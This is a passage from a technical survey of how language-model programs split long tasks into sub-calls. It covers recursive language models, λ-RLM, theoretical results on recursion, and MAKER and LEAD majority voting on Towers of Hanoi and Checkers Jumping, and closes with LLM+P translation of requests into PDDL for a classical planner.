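Qwen3-Coder's score on OOLONG fell from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to syntax errors. Qwen3-Coder wrote invalid code much more often than GPT-5 did, even in runs that ended with the right answer. At depth 1 only the main model writes code, but at depth 2 the sub-calls also write code, so they produce invalid code too, and their failed outputs go back to the main model.

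This explanation is plausible, but they counted errors only in runs at depth 1 and did not measure how errors spread at greater depths. It also cannot be the full explanation, because the same change in depth raised Qwen3-Coder's score on BrowseComp-Plus from 44.7 to 68.0. The model's average over the four benchmarks fell only slightly, from 43.0 to 41.8.

Other failures were unrelated to syntax. In one OOLONG-Pairs run, Qwen3-Coder stored a complete list of pairs in a variable during its first turn. It then checked the list and rebuilt it with new sub-calls several times. Finally, it wrote an incorrect answer instead of using the stored list.

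### Runaway sub-calls

When a model writes its own loops, one careless line of code can trigger far too many calls. Qwen3-Coder sometimes made a separate sub-call for every line of the prompt, which took hundreds or thousands of calls for a simple question, while GPT-5 made about ten. Zhang and colleagues had written their instructions for GPT-5, and for Qwen3-Coder they had to add a warning that advised putting about 200,000 characters into each call. GPT-5 did not need the warning.

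Costs therefore vary widely between runs. The median RLM run with GPT-5 was cheaper than a single call to GPT-5 with the full prompt, but the average cost was higher because some runs went on for a long time without finding an answer. The paper leaves limits on spending to future work. A developer can cap the number of turns or calls, but the run may then stop before the model has an answer.

The problem persists in newer models. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) tested RLMs on eight sets of long tasks. The small Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 697 sub-calls per task, but made none in about half of its runs. The more capable Qwen3.8-27B averaged 87, but about a third of its runs still reached the 40-turn limit.

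### Hints on how to split a problem

RLMs can also split up problems that are short to state but need long reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2, with and without detailed hints, on LongCoT-mini, a benchmark of problems made of many sub-problems that depend on one another.

| | GPT-5.2 alone | GPT-5.2 alone, with hints | RLM, depth 1 | RLM, depth 1, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
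| Maths | 26.0 | 37.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 27.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 32.0 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 19.1 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 30.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Overall | 38.7 | 28.6 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

Without hints, the RLM improved the overall score from 38.7 to 50.6. Scores rose greatly in logic and chess, but fell from 26.0 to 5.6 in mathematics and from 40.4 to 11.0 in computer science. With hints, the overall score rose to 65.6, and the mathematics and computer science scores recovered.

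The hints tell the model to have a sub-call list the sub-problems and their dependencies, then to solve them in order, passing each one to a fresh sub-call with the answers it depends on. The model should check every answer before using it and store it in a table. It should not do any of the mathematics itself or write code that does. This procedure is close to what a programmer would write in an LLM program, so the best result on this benchmark comes from a decomposition that people designed and the model carried out. GPT-5.2 could not carry it out without a Python session, since similar hints lowered its overall score to 28.6. Mathematics was the only area where the plain model with hints did better than the RLM with hints.

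### An independent reproduction

Wang (2026) repeated part of the work in *Think, But Don't Overthink* with two other open-weight models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. The benchmarks were OOLONG, with inputs of up to about 65,000 tokens, and S-NIAH, in which the model has to find one fact hidden in a long text.

| | DeepSeek v3.2, S-NIAH | Kimi K2, S-NIAH | DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | Kimi K2, OOLONG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
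| Model alone | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 42.1 | 60.0 |
| RLM, depth 2 | 70.0 | 90.0 | 33.7 | 55.0 |

Depth 2 never beat depth 1, and the plain model did best in three of the four columns. The exception was DeepSeek on OOLONG, where recursion raised the score from 0.0 to 42.1. This does not show that recursion helped DeepSeek reason, because Wang found that the plain model had worked out the answers but gave them in long explanations instead of the required format.

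Each condition had one run with 20 questions, so each question is worth about 5 points. The drop in Kimi K2's OOLONG score from 60.0 to 55.0 could easily be chance, and so could DeepSeek's from 42.1 to 33.7. The loss of more than 26 points when Kimi K2 went from working alone to depth 1 is harder to attribute to chance, and so is the increase in running time. DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds per S-NIAH question on its own, 89.3 at depth 1 and 344.5 at depth 2.

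The logs show some of the ways runs failed. When asked for the "special magic numbers" in a text, DeepSeek at depth 2 listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics from its training data instead of the number in the text. Kimi K2 sometimes returned Python code instead of the result of running it. In another run, DeepSeek spent over 12 minutes writing out and rechecking its reasoning, and its answer was also in the wrong format.

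GPT-5 is a different model, and its gains come mostly from harder tasks, so these results do not contradict them. Together, the two sets of results suggest that recursion helps when a single call cannot do the task and the model writes reliable code. If the model can do the task in one call, recursion adds new ways to fail.

### Fixed operators in place of free code

*The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (Roy, Ji and colleagues, 2026) keeps the prompt in a variable but does not let the model write the code that controls the recursion. Its system, λ-RLM, has a small library of tested operators that split a text, apply a function to every piece, filter the pieces, and combine the results. The λ refers to the lambda calculus, a minimal formal language in which everything is a function. Functions in it have no names, so a function cannot call itself by name. The Y-combinator is the standard way to make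 recursion possible without names.

The model first chooses the type of task from a short menu, which includes searching, classifying and summarizing. Ordinary code then selects a fixed plan for that type. If M is the model, P the text and τ the longest piece that M should receive, the core of the plan is

Φ(P) = M(P) if P is no longer than τ,

Φ(P) = combine(Φ(P_1), …, Φ(P_k)) otherwise,

where P_1 to P_k are k equal pieces of P. For a text of n tokens, the recursion depth and the number of model calls are

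d = ⌈log_k(n/τ)⌉ and N = k^d + 1.

Suppose that the text has 1,000,000 tokens, τ is 100,000 and each split produces two pieces. After three splits the pieces still have 125,000 tokens, so a fourth is needed and d is 4. The fourth split leaves 16 pieces, and the call that chooses the task type brings N to 17. A user can work out the approximate cost before the run begins, and the recursion is certain to end because the pieces keep getting smaller.

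In tests with nine models on four tasks, λ-RLM was more accurate than an ordinary RLM in 29 of 36 comparisons, and it was about three to six times as fast. It won all 12 comparisons with weak models but only 6 of 12 with strong ones. Strong models did better with free-form code on questions about software repositories, where they could do things the fixed operators do not allow, such as splitting files by function or rereading something.

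The exact figures from Roy and colleagues need some caution, because three of the four scores they give for Qwen3-235B without recursion are identical to those published for GPT-5 in the original RLM paper. Their theory is also weaker than it looks. They claim that accuracy falls only as a power of the text's length, but their worst-case bound requires every piece to be right, and the probability of that falls exponentially as the number of pieces grows. Their proof that splitting in two is best concerns cost alone, and elsewhere they describe two pieces as too few for good accuracy.

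λ-RLM gives up most of what made the RLM different from an LLM program. People wrote the possible decompositions in advance, and the model only picks one.

### What recursion saves in theory

In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) study recursion in a simpler setting without Python. Their recursive model is a language model with two special commands. "Call" pauses the current context and opens a new one that contains only a sub-problem. "Return" closes that context and passes its answer back, without the reasoning that led to it. Paused contexts can be kept in ordinary storage, so the context window only has to hold the active one.

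Let S(n) be the length allowed for a single context when the input has length n, with S(n) at least n. The main theorem states that

TIME(2^O(S(n))) ⊆ RM(O(S(n)), ∞, ∞).

The left side is the set of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in S(n). The right side is the set that recursive models can solve with contexts of length proportional to S(n) and no limit on recursion depth or total steps. Without recursion, a model that writes all its reasoning into one context of that length can solve only problems that take up to roughly S(n)² steps, and it would need an exponentially longer context to match the recursive model.

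Recursive calls save context because they compute facts about earlier steps when needed, so the model doesn't have to keep a full record of the computation. For example, if a simple computer changes one memory cell per step, the contents of a cell after step t can be worked out from a few facts about the computer's state after step t − 1, and a separate call can compute each fact. Each context then holds the input, a step number, a cell number and a few answers. The numbers are short, since 40 binary digits are enough to identify any step in a computation of a trillion steps.

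Recursion saves only context. The calls may be nested exponentially deep, and the model may solve the same sub-problem repeatedly unless something stores the answers. Recursion also doesn't shorten the input, so a call that needs to read all of it must still have room for it.

If the recursion depth has a fixed limit D, the advantage disappears. At most D contexts then exist at once, with a total length of at most D · S(n), so an ordinary program with memory proportional to S(n) could store them all. The recursive model can therefore solve only the problems that such a program can, and a model with a single context can already solve those if it regularly summarizes its work and discards the rest. When S(n) is a polynomial in n, a model with limited depth can solve only problems in the class PSPACE, which includes classical planning, whereas one with unlimited depth can solve those in EXPTIME,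 which most researchers believe is larger.

Yang and colleagues conclude that shallow methods, which they say include RLMs, are no more powerful than summarization. However, Zhang and colleagues say in their 2026 paper that an RLM of depth 1 is as expressive as deeper ones. The two statements seem to be about different systems. In the theorem, everything a context stores counts toward its length, while an RLM can keep an unlimited amount of data in Python variables and loop over it.

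### Finding the decomposition

The theorem shows that every computable problem has a suitable decomposition, and that a transformer with the right weights could carry out each step. It does not show that training will produce those weights, or that a model will find the decomposition for a new problem. The decomposition in the proof, where each question concerns one memory cell, would also be far too slow for most purposes.

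The experiments by Yang and colleagues leave this question open, because the training showed the models how to break up the problems. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on the steps of a standard search procedure for logic puzzles. It decided correctly whether a puzzle had a solution in 98% of easy cases and 95% of medium ones. On hard puzzles, which were not in its training data, it scored 64%, where guessing would give 50%. In the other experiment, a tiny model learned to reproduce an exact solver's analysis of Go positions on a 4×4 board. On analyses longer than those in its training data, it got 38.5% entirely right, compared with 1.0% for a model that wrote everything into one context. It needed at most 54 tokens of context at a time, while the other model needed up to 16,356.

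Separate contexts may make it easier to learn a rule that generalizes. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that a model with a single context can represent the same rule as a recursive one, but may learn a shortcut instead. For example, the result of an inner step might equal the final answer throughout the training data. A model that can see that result may learn to copy it, and will fail once the two differ. A recursive model solves each sub-problem without seeing the surrounding text, so it cannot use this shortcut.

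Several groups now train models to split problems. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to teach a model when and how to delegate to copies of itself, and report that it can then solve much harder tasks than those it was trained on. According to *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), splitting a problem, solving the parts and judging the results are separate abilities that each need their own training signal. The paper also notes that most work so far has trained models only at depth 1.

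Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed that training can substantially improve a model's performance as an RLM. They had Claude Opus 5.5 devise a way to split up each of eight kinds of task and build practice tasks for it, then trained Qwen3.8-27B on successful runs. Qwen's average score as an RLM rose from 46.1 to 58.5. It made sub-calls in 97% of its runs, up from 43%, and hardly ever reached the turn limit. The decompositions still came from outside the trained model, but from a stronger model rather than a person.

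They then gave the trained model chains of four tasks, in which each correct answer unlocked the next task. It solved 55.2% of the chains, working through all four tasks in one context. When it was given a hint to solve one task and pass the rest to a recursive call, it solved only 47.2%. Training on examples of that strategy raised the share to 77.5%. The original Qwen3.8-27B, which often failed the individual tasks, fell from 19.3% to 9.9% after training on the same examples.

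## How errors build up over many steps, and how voting corrects them

Dividing a task among many model calls keeps each prompt short, but the task still fails if one call makes an error that nothing corrects. At 99% accuracy per step, a model has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps and about a one in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000. For s steps with an error rate of ε, the probability of success is (1 − ε)^s, which is close to e^(−εs). Halving the error rate therefore only doubles the number of steps a model can complete with a given probability. An even chance of completing a million steps would require an error rate of about one in 1.4 million.

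A program can reduce errors without a better model by repeating each call several times and choosing among the replies by vote, so that one bad reply no longer ruins the task. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used this method in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025) to complete a puzzle of more than a million moves with a small, inexpensive model.

### Towers of Hanoi as a test

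Towers of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks the shortest solution has 2^D − 1 moves, so 10 disks need 1,023 moves and 20 disks need 1,048,575.

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Apple, made the puzzle a well-known test of language models. The leading reasoning models of the time did well with up to five or six disks, but with more disks their success rate fell to zero. Critics replied that the models were running out of room for their answers. To test this, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each prompt from the position the previous reply had reached. The model still failed consistently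 at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, mostly making legal moves back and forth without ever finishing.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues concluded that the failures partly reflect a limit on reasoning. But compounding errors could also cause them. Solving the puzzle with eight disks takes 255 moves, so a model that gets each move right 99% of the time would finish without an error only 8% of the time. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation with a version of the puzzle in which shuffled disk labels rule out memorized solutions. Accuracy fell with the number of moves, as expected if small random errors accumulate. Shorter replies cannot prevent this accumulation if the program never corrects a wrong move.

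### One move per call, with votes

MAKER, the system that Meyerson and colleagues built, handles each move separately. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk. The reply must give the next move and the resulting positions, which go into the prompt for the following move. For each move, the program runs a loop like this:

```
votes = {}
while True:
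    reply = model(prompt(positions, last_move))
    if too_long(reply) or badly_formatted(reply):
        continue
    answer = parse(reply)
    votes[answer] = votes.get(answer, 0) + 1
    if lead(votes) >= k:
        return answer
```

`lead` is the number of votes by which the most common answer is ahead of the second most common. Two replies count as the same answer only if their moves and positions both match exactly.

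### The probability of an error-free run

Suppose that each reply is right with probability p, that replies are independent, and that all wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case. If the right answer wins after n wrong votes, it must have n + k right ones. Any particular order of those votes has probability

p^(n+k) · (1 − p)^n.

Now turn every right vote into a wrong one and vice versa. The result is a race that the wrong answer wins, with probability

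(1 − p)^(n+k) · p^n.

The first race is (p/(1 − p))^k times as probable as the second, whatever n is, and every race has exactly one such mirror image. So these are also the overall odds in favour of the right answer, and a step is right with probability

p_step = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

A task of s steps needs all of them to be right, which has probability

p_task = p_step^s.

For the 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle, this gives:

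| Required lead k | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 0% | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 0% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Each extra vote in the required lead divides the odds of an error by p/(1 − p), which is 99 when p is 0.99. A task 99 times as long therefore needs a lead only one vote larger for about the same chance of success, which means that k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a target probability t, the smallest sufficient lead is

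k = ⌈ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p)⌉.

The right answer's lead over its rival grows by an average of 2p − 1 with each vote, so a step takes about k/(2p − 1) calls, or 4.1 when p = 0.99 and k = 4. The total number of calls grows in proportion to s · ln s, only slightly faster than the number of steps, s.

### Why longer replies cost more

A program could save calls by prompting for m moves at a time. However, a reply is then entirely right only with probability p^m, and wrong replies can differ from one another in many ways, so the program has to collect more replies before enough of them match. If c is the cost of generating one move, Meyerson and colleagues put the expected cost of the task at about

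c · s · k / (p^(m−1) · (2p − 1)).

The term p^(m−1) makes the cost grow exponentially with m. With p = 0.99 and the same k, 10-move replies cost 9% more than one-move replies, 100-move replies cost 2.7 times as much, and 1,000-move replies cost about 23,000 times as much.

The formula assumes that a model is as accurate in a long reply as in a short one, which favors long replies. But it also treats cost as proportional to the number of moves, ignoring the fixed cost of sending the rules and strategy with every call. With 10 moves per reply, that text would be sent only a tenth as often, and the saving could easily outweigh the extra 9%. The argument rules out very long replies, but it doesn't prove that one move per call is cheapest.

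### The 20-disk run

Meyerson and colleagues first estimated each model's error rate on a random sample of moves. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, made the fewest errors among the proprietary models, but the smaller gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest expected cost. Its error rate was on the order of one in a thousand, so k = 3 was enough for a 95% chance of success. The full run of 1,048,575 moves had no errors. Most moves needed only three votes, so nearly all the cost came from the first three rounds.

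The program rejected replies that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Roughly one in ten replies of more than about 700 tokens was wrong. In one, the model made an early mistake about which disks it could move, then repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Such replies were so rare that rejecting them hardly changed the average error rate, but it did reduce the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, this should have happened on no more than one or two moves in the whole run. It happened on many more when the researchers counted long replies and repaired faulty formatting, because errors tended to recur on the same moves.

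The format check also partly validates the content of a reply. MAKER's published code rejects any reply whose positions do not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once, which catches replies where the model has lost or duplicated a disk.

Move 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. The correct move was disk 2 from the third peg to the second. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but some replies reversed the third peg's list, treated disk 14 as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. These replies gave two different wrong answers, because some wrote disk 13 at the start of the list and others at the end. The right answer eventually pulled ahead of both. Both wrong answers leave a larger disk on top of a smaller one, so a few lines of rule-checking code would have rejected them immediately.

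### What the system was given

The prompt included a strategy that determines every move. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk. Meyerson and colleagues gave the model this strategy to separate carrying out a strategy from devising one. They add that models most often suggest this strategy when the prompt contains none.

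The researchers also chose how to divide the task into steps. They regard finding a good decomposition as a separate, open problem, and acknowledge that it may not be feasible to find one for some important tasks. In a preliminary experiment, gpt-4.1-mini proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, and votes were used to choose among the proposals and among the answers. With enough votes, it solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers.

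The authors acknowledge that a short program can solve Towers of Hanoi, but they wanted a test of execution that can grow to any length. They argue that aiming for zero errors is worthwhile even if most real tasks tolerate a few mistakes, because some safety-critical systems tolerate none and because doing so exposes problems that would otherwise go unnoticed. These are fair reasons for using the puzzle. However, its moves are all much alike, and the formula depends on that because it uses the same value of p for every step.

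### Errors that gather on a few hard steps

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, March 2026) tested the same kind of voting on a puzzle with less uniform steps. Checkers Jumping has a row of 2n + 1 cells, with n red checkers at one end, n blue ones at the other and an empty cell between them. The two colours must change places. Checkers move only forward, by sliding into the empty cell or jumping over one checker of the other colour. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, which is 195 for n = 13. As in MAKER, the prompt explained the strategy, and the model had to give the move and the resulting board.

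In Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step. In Checkers Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but from n = 12 onwards o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on a few steps. GPT-5.2 had similar trouble at n = 15.

Voting makes errors more likely at such steps. If p is 0.4 and the wrong replies agree, the formula gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning with k = 3 and less than 2% with k = 10. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that as votes accumulate, a wrong answer more probable than the right one is certain to get more votes. Because each call receives only the latest board, later calls cannot detect the mistake or go back to correct it. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck.

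When the models made errors, they usually chose the right move but copied the board incorrectly. If a red checker joined a long row of red checkers, o4-mini tended to write one too few red checkers, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might help, since Towers of Hanoi gives every disk its own number.

An LLM program could avoid most of these errors by letting code update the board after each move. Pushkin and Abbé excluded such tools to study the models' own abilities. Their voting baseline also left out MAKER's rejection of suspicious replies, and they say it is unclear whether rejection would catch systematic errors. Rejection would probably have caught many of the errors here, since the faulty boards had the wrong number of cells, which a check like MAKER's count of the disks would detect.

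### Looking several moves ahead

LEAD (Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition) gives the model more context at difficult steps. It works as follows:

1. The program collects n single-move replies for the current board. If they all agree, it accepts the answer.
2. If they disagree, the program prompts for eight moves in a row, starting once from the current board and once from the previous one.
3. It discards any sequence that contradicts the move it has already made.
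4. Each remaining sequence casts one vote for the current move, and the program keeps collecting sequences until one answer leads by three.

Starting earlier helps because a move that is hard at the beginning of a reply may be easy in the middle. On its hardest step at n = 15, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when its reply began with that step, 74% when it began one move earlier and 100% when it began two moves earlier. The replies that began one move earlier also got their first move right 74% of the time, so those that started correctly seem to have stayed correct. If so, discarding replies with a wrong first move leaves almost only correct votes.

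Pushkin and Abbé report the following percentages of puzzles solved:

| Model and n | Moves | One call per move | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini, 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini, 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2, 13 | 195 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2, 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2, 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
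| GPT-5.2, 17 | 323 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Qwen3-235B, 14 | 224 | 0 | 100 | 84 |
| Qwen3-235B, 15 | 255 | 0 | 94 | 96 |
| Qwen3-235B, 16 | 288 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

With ordinary voting, GPT-5.2 solved 100% of puzzles at n = 14, none at n = 15 and 96% at n = 16. One hard step matters far more in these puzzles than a few dozen extra moves. LEAD did better in most cases, though ordinary voting did better for Qwen3-235B at n = 14. When Pushkin and Abbé removed parts of LEAD, the overlapping starting points were the most important. Without them, o4-mini's success rate at n = 13 fell from 76% to zero.

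LEAD uses more tokens than ordinary voting. At n = 13, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per puzzle with LEAD, compared with 1.5 million with ordinary voting. LEAD also needs some disagreement among the first-step votes to catch an error. If a wrong answer comes up 90% of the time, all 17 replies will give it in about 17% of cases, and the program will then accept it without looking ahead. For GPT-5.2 at n = 17 and Qwen3-235B at n = 16, Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of first-step votes to 70. GPT-5.2 then used about 43.5 million tokens per puzzle.

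### When voting helps outside puzzles

Voting works best when a model's errors are scattered. If replies share a cause of error, extra votes add little. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the effective number of independent voters among n correlated ones as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ),

where γ measures how strongly the votes are correlated. With γ = 0.1, even a thousand votes give no steadier a result than about 10 independent ones. Correlation that merely adds noise still lets the majority converge on the truth, but no number of votes can rescue a case where most voters are likely to be wrong together.

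Mixing different models might reduce shared errors, since Pushkin and Abbé found that each model had trouble with largely different steps. But mixing models did not help with the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model scored 90.5%. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not reveal which model was right.

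The most ambitious claim for voting in business comes from a vendor, Lyzr, whose system splits work on invoices, support tickets and contracts into small steps and has several models vote on each. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) report that the error rate per step fell from 5% to 0.11% with five votes, and to 3.4 per million with up to 13. The figure of 3.4 per million is hard to believe, because they also report a correlation of about 0.08 between the errors of different model families. With that correlation, their own formula gives about 4,000 errors per million, however many models vote.

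Agents gain less from voting, partly because an early mistake affects every later step. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a majority vote over complete runs of multi-step tasks improved accuracy by at most two points. Treating disagreement between runs as a warning sign was more useful. When the system answered only if all three runs agreed, accuracy rose by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but the system answered only 54–62% of the questions.

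Voting on individual actions has a different problem, which is that the program must recognize when two replies mean the same thing. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) tested this kind of voting on agents that use websites. On the benchmark Online-Mind2Web, the success rate fell from 22.6% with one candidate action to 15.1% with a vote among 20, probably because equivalent actions with different wording split the vote. This problem hardly arises in Towers of Hanoi, where each move and position has only one correct form.

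The best size of step also depends on the task. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, divided five tax decisions among different numbers of model-based workers, without voting. One worker got 72% of cases right, five narrow workers got 77%, and two intermediate arrangements each got 83%. The test used only 40 synthetic cases, so the differences are not conclusive. When Santos inserted a false record in the correct format, accuracy fell in every arrangement, and it fell most in the most finely divided ones.

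If code can check a step directly, a vote may be unnecessary. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, used a computer algebra system to check expressions as a model wrote a derivation. When a check failed, the software reported the mistake and the model continued from there. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points across three models, with only 6–7% more tokens. By comparison, a vote with k = 3 needs at least three complete replies for every step.

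## LLM+P: translating a request for a classical planner

When a program calls a language model for every step of a task, the risk of failure grows with the number of steps. In LLM+P, the model writes a single problem file and a classical planner uses it to find the whole plan, so a plan of 200 actions needs no more model calls than a plan of 12. The model can still make mistakes, but the risk depends mainly on how many facts the problem file has to contain rather than the number of steps.

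### From request to plan

The input is an English description of the task, including its objects, starting situation and goal. In the version Liu and colleagues tested, GPT-4 writes the problem file, Fast Downward searches for a plan, and GPT-4 translates the plan back into English.

The method treats PDDL as one more language. Models of the time planned badly but translated well between human languages, so Liu and colleagues expected GPT-4 to translate English into PDDL without any extra training. They make three assumptions:

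- The robot already knows when to use LLM+P. It has to recognize from a conversation that a request calls for planning, and the method does not help with that.
- A human expert has written the domain file. With such a file, a robot bartender could work out how to make a cocktail it has never made before. Whether a model could write this file is a separate question.
- The prompt includes one worked example, which pairs the description of a simple task from the same domain with its problem file.

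### The five-block problem

In the example from Liu and colleagues, block b1 is on the table, with b2, b4, b3 and b5 stacked on it in that order. The goal is to have b4 on b1 and b1 on b2 in one stack, and b3 on b5 in another. GPT-4's own plan failed at the fourth move, which put b2 on b5 when b3 was already on b5.

GPT-4 also made mistakes when it was asked to write a problem file without being shown a worked example. The file looked like correct PDDL, but it used `(empty)` for the fact that the arm is empty, and the domain file doesn't define that predicate. It also omitted the fact that b1 is on the table, which was in the description.

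Either mistake alone prevents a plan. A planner rejects a file with an unknown predicate. If someone corrected the name, the planner would still treat the missing fact as false, so b1 would be neither on the table nor on another block. The arm can only lift a block from one of those two places, so it could never lift b1 and put it on b2, as the goal requires.

GPT-4 had to guess the name of the predicate, because the prompts that Liu and colleagues print do not include the domain file. The worked example supplies the missing vocabulary. It describes a different tower of five blocks, and its problem file contains both `(arm-empty)` and `(on-table b4)`. With this example in the prompt, GPT-4 wrote a file that the planner could solve. Without its header, a correct file looks like this:

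```
(:objects b1 b2 b3 b4 b5)
(:init (on-table b1) (on b2 b1) (on b4 b2)
       (on b3 b4) (on b5 b3) (clear b5)
       (arm-empty))
(:goal (and (on b1 b2) (on b4 b1) (on b3 b5)))
```

The planner returned 12 actions. Moving one block takes two actions, so each row below shows two of the planner's actions beside the matching move from GPT-4's own plan.

| Planner's actions | GPT-4's own plan |
|---|---|
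| `(unstack b5 b3)`, `(putdown b5)` | b5 to the table |
| `(unstack b3 b4)`, `(stack b3 b5)` | b3 onto b5 |
| `(unstack b4 b2)`, `(putdown b4)` | b4 to the table |
| `(unstack b2 b1)`, `(putdown b2)` | b2 onto b5 (not allowed) |
| `(pickup b1)`, `(stack b1 b2)` | b1 onto b2 |
| `(pickup b4)`, `(stack b4 b1)` | b4 onto b1 |

The plans differ only in the fourth move. No shorter plan exists, because every block has to move at least once and b4 has to move twice. The arm must first move b4 out of the way to reach b2 and b1, and it can put b4 on b1 only after that. The minimum is therefore six moves of two actions each.

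### Results on seven domains

Liu and colleagues tested the method on seven domains from past planning competitions, with 20 automatically generated tasks in each. Besides blocks world, the domains were Barman (mixing cocktails), Floortile (painting patterns on floor tiles), Grippers (carrying objects between rooms), Storage (moving crates with hoists), Termes (building towers by carrying blocks and climbing on them) and Tyreworld (replacing flat tyres).

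The LLM+P experiments used the version of GPT-4 available in September 2023. Fast Downward had up to 200 seconds per task and ran in two configurations. One returns only optimal plans, and the other, LAMA, served as a fallback that accepts suboptimal ones.

One baseline was GPT-4 planning directly, with and without a worked example. Another was Tree of Thoughts, in which a program searches through partial plans while the model proposes the next actions and rates how promising each partial plan is. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with an optimal plan. Parentheses show the percentage solved with any correct plan, where that is higher.

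| | LLM+P | LLM+P, no example | Direct planning | Direct planning, no example | Tree of Thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | 20 (100) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocks world | 90 | 0 | 15 (30) | 20 | 0 (5) |
| Floortile | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grippers | 95 (100) | 0 | 35 (50) | 25 (60) | 10 (20) |
| Storage | 85 | 0 | 0 (25) | 0 | 0 |
| Termes | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tyreworld | 10 (90) | 0 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
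| Average | 46 (69) | 0 | 9 (17) | 7 (12) | 1 (4) |

LLM+P found optimal plans for 64 of the 140 tasks (about 46%). With the fallback planner, it found correct plans, optimal or not, for 97 tasks (about 69%). These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that LLM+P finds optimal solutions for most problems.

GPT-4 produced a plan for every task when it planned directly, but most of these plans broke the rules. In blocks world it failed to track which blocks were clear, and in Barman it reused shot glasses without cleaning them. In Floortile, one plan had a robot paint a tile that was not next to it.

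Tree of Thoughts did even worse. GPT-4 ranked the partial plans reasonably well but often failed to tell whether a plan had reached the goal. Most runs made so many model calls that they hit the 200-second limit, so the low scores are partly due to how slow model calls were in 2023.

More recent tests by Corrêa and colleagues show that these baselines are out of date. The table still provides useful information about translation, including the kinds of error that make it fail.

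Without an example, GPT-4 had no way to know the predicate names, so LLM+P's zeros in that condition are less informative than they look. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, put the domain file into every prompt and tested models with and without a worked example. The example still improved results in several settings.

### Translation errors and search timeouts

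LLM+P can fail in two ways that need different fixes. The problem file can be wrong, which a better translation can help prevent, or the planner can run out of time, which a faster or less demanding planner can help prevent.

The zero in Floortile comes from errors in translation. Liu and colleagues report that most of their failures were due to faulty problem files, including Floortile files that left tiles disconnected. A robot can move between two tiles only if the file lists them as neighbours. A four-by-four floor has 24 pairs of neighbouring tiles, which makes 48 facts if the file lists each pair in both directions. If a model had a 98% chance of getting each fact right and errors were independent, it would get the whole list right 38% of the time.

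The low scores for optimal plans in Barman and Tyreworld come from search timeouts. LAMA solved all 20 Barman tasks and 18 of the 20 Tyreworld tasks, so nearly all the problem files were solvable. The optimal planner solved only four Barman tasks and two Tyreworld tasks in the time allowed. Before returning a plan, an optimal planner has to rule out every better one, which often means examining far more states. A user who doesn't need an optimal plan can avoid most of these timeouts by using LAMA.

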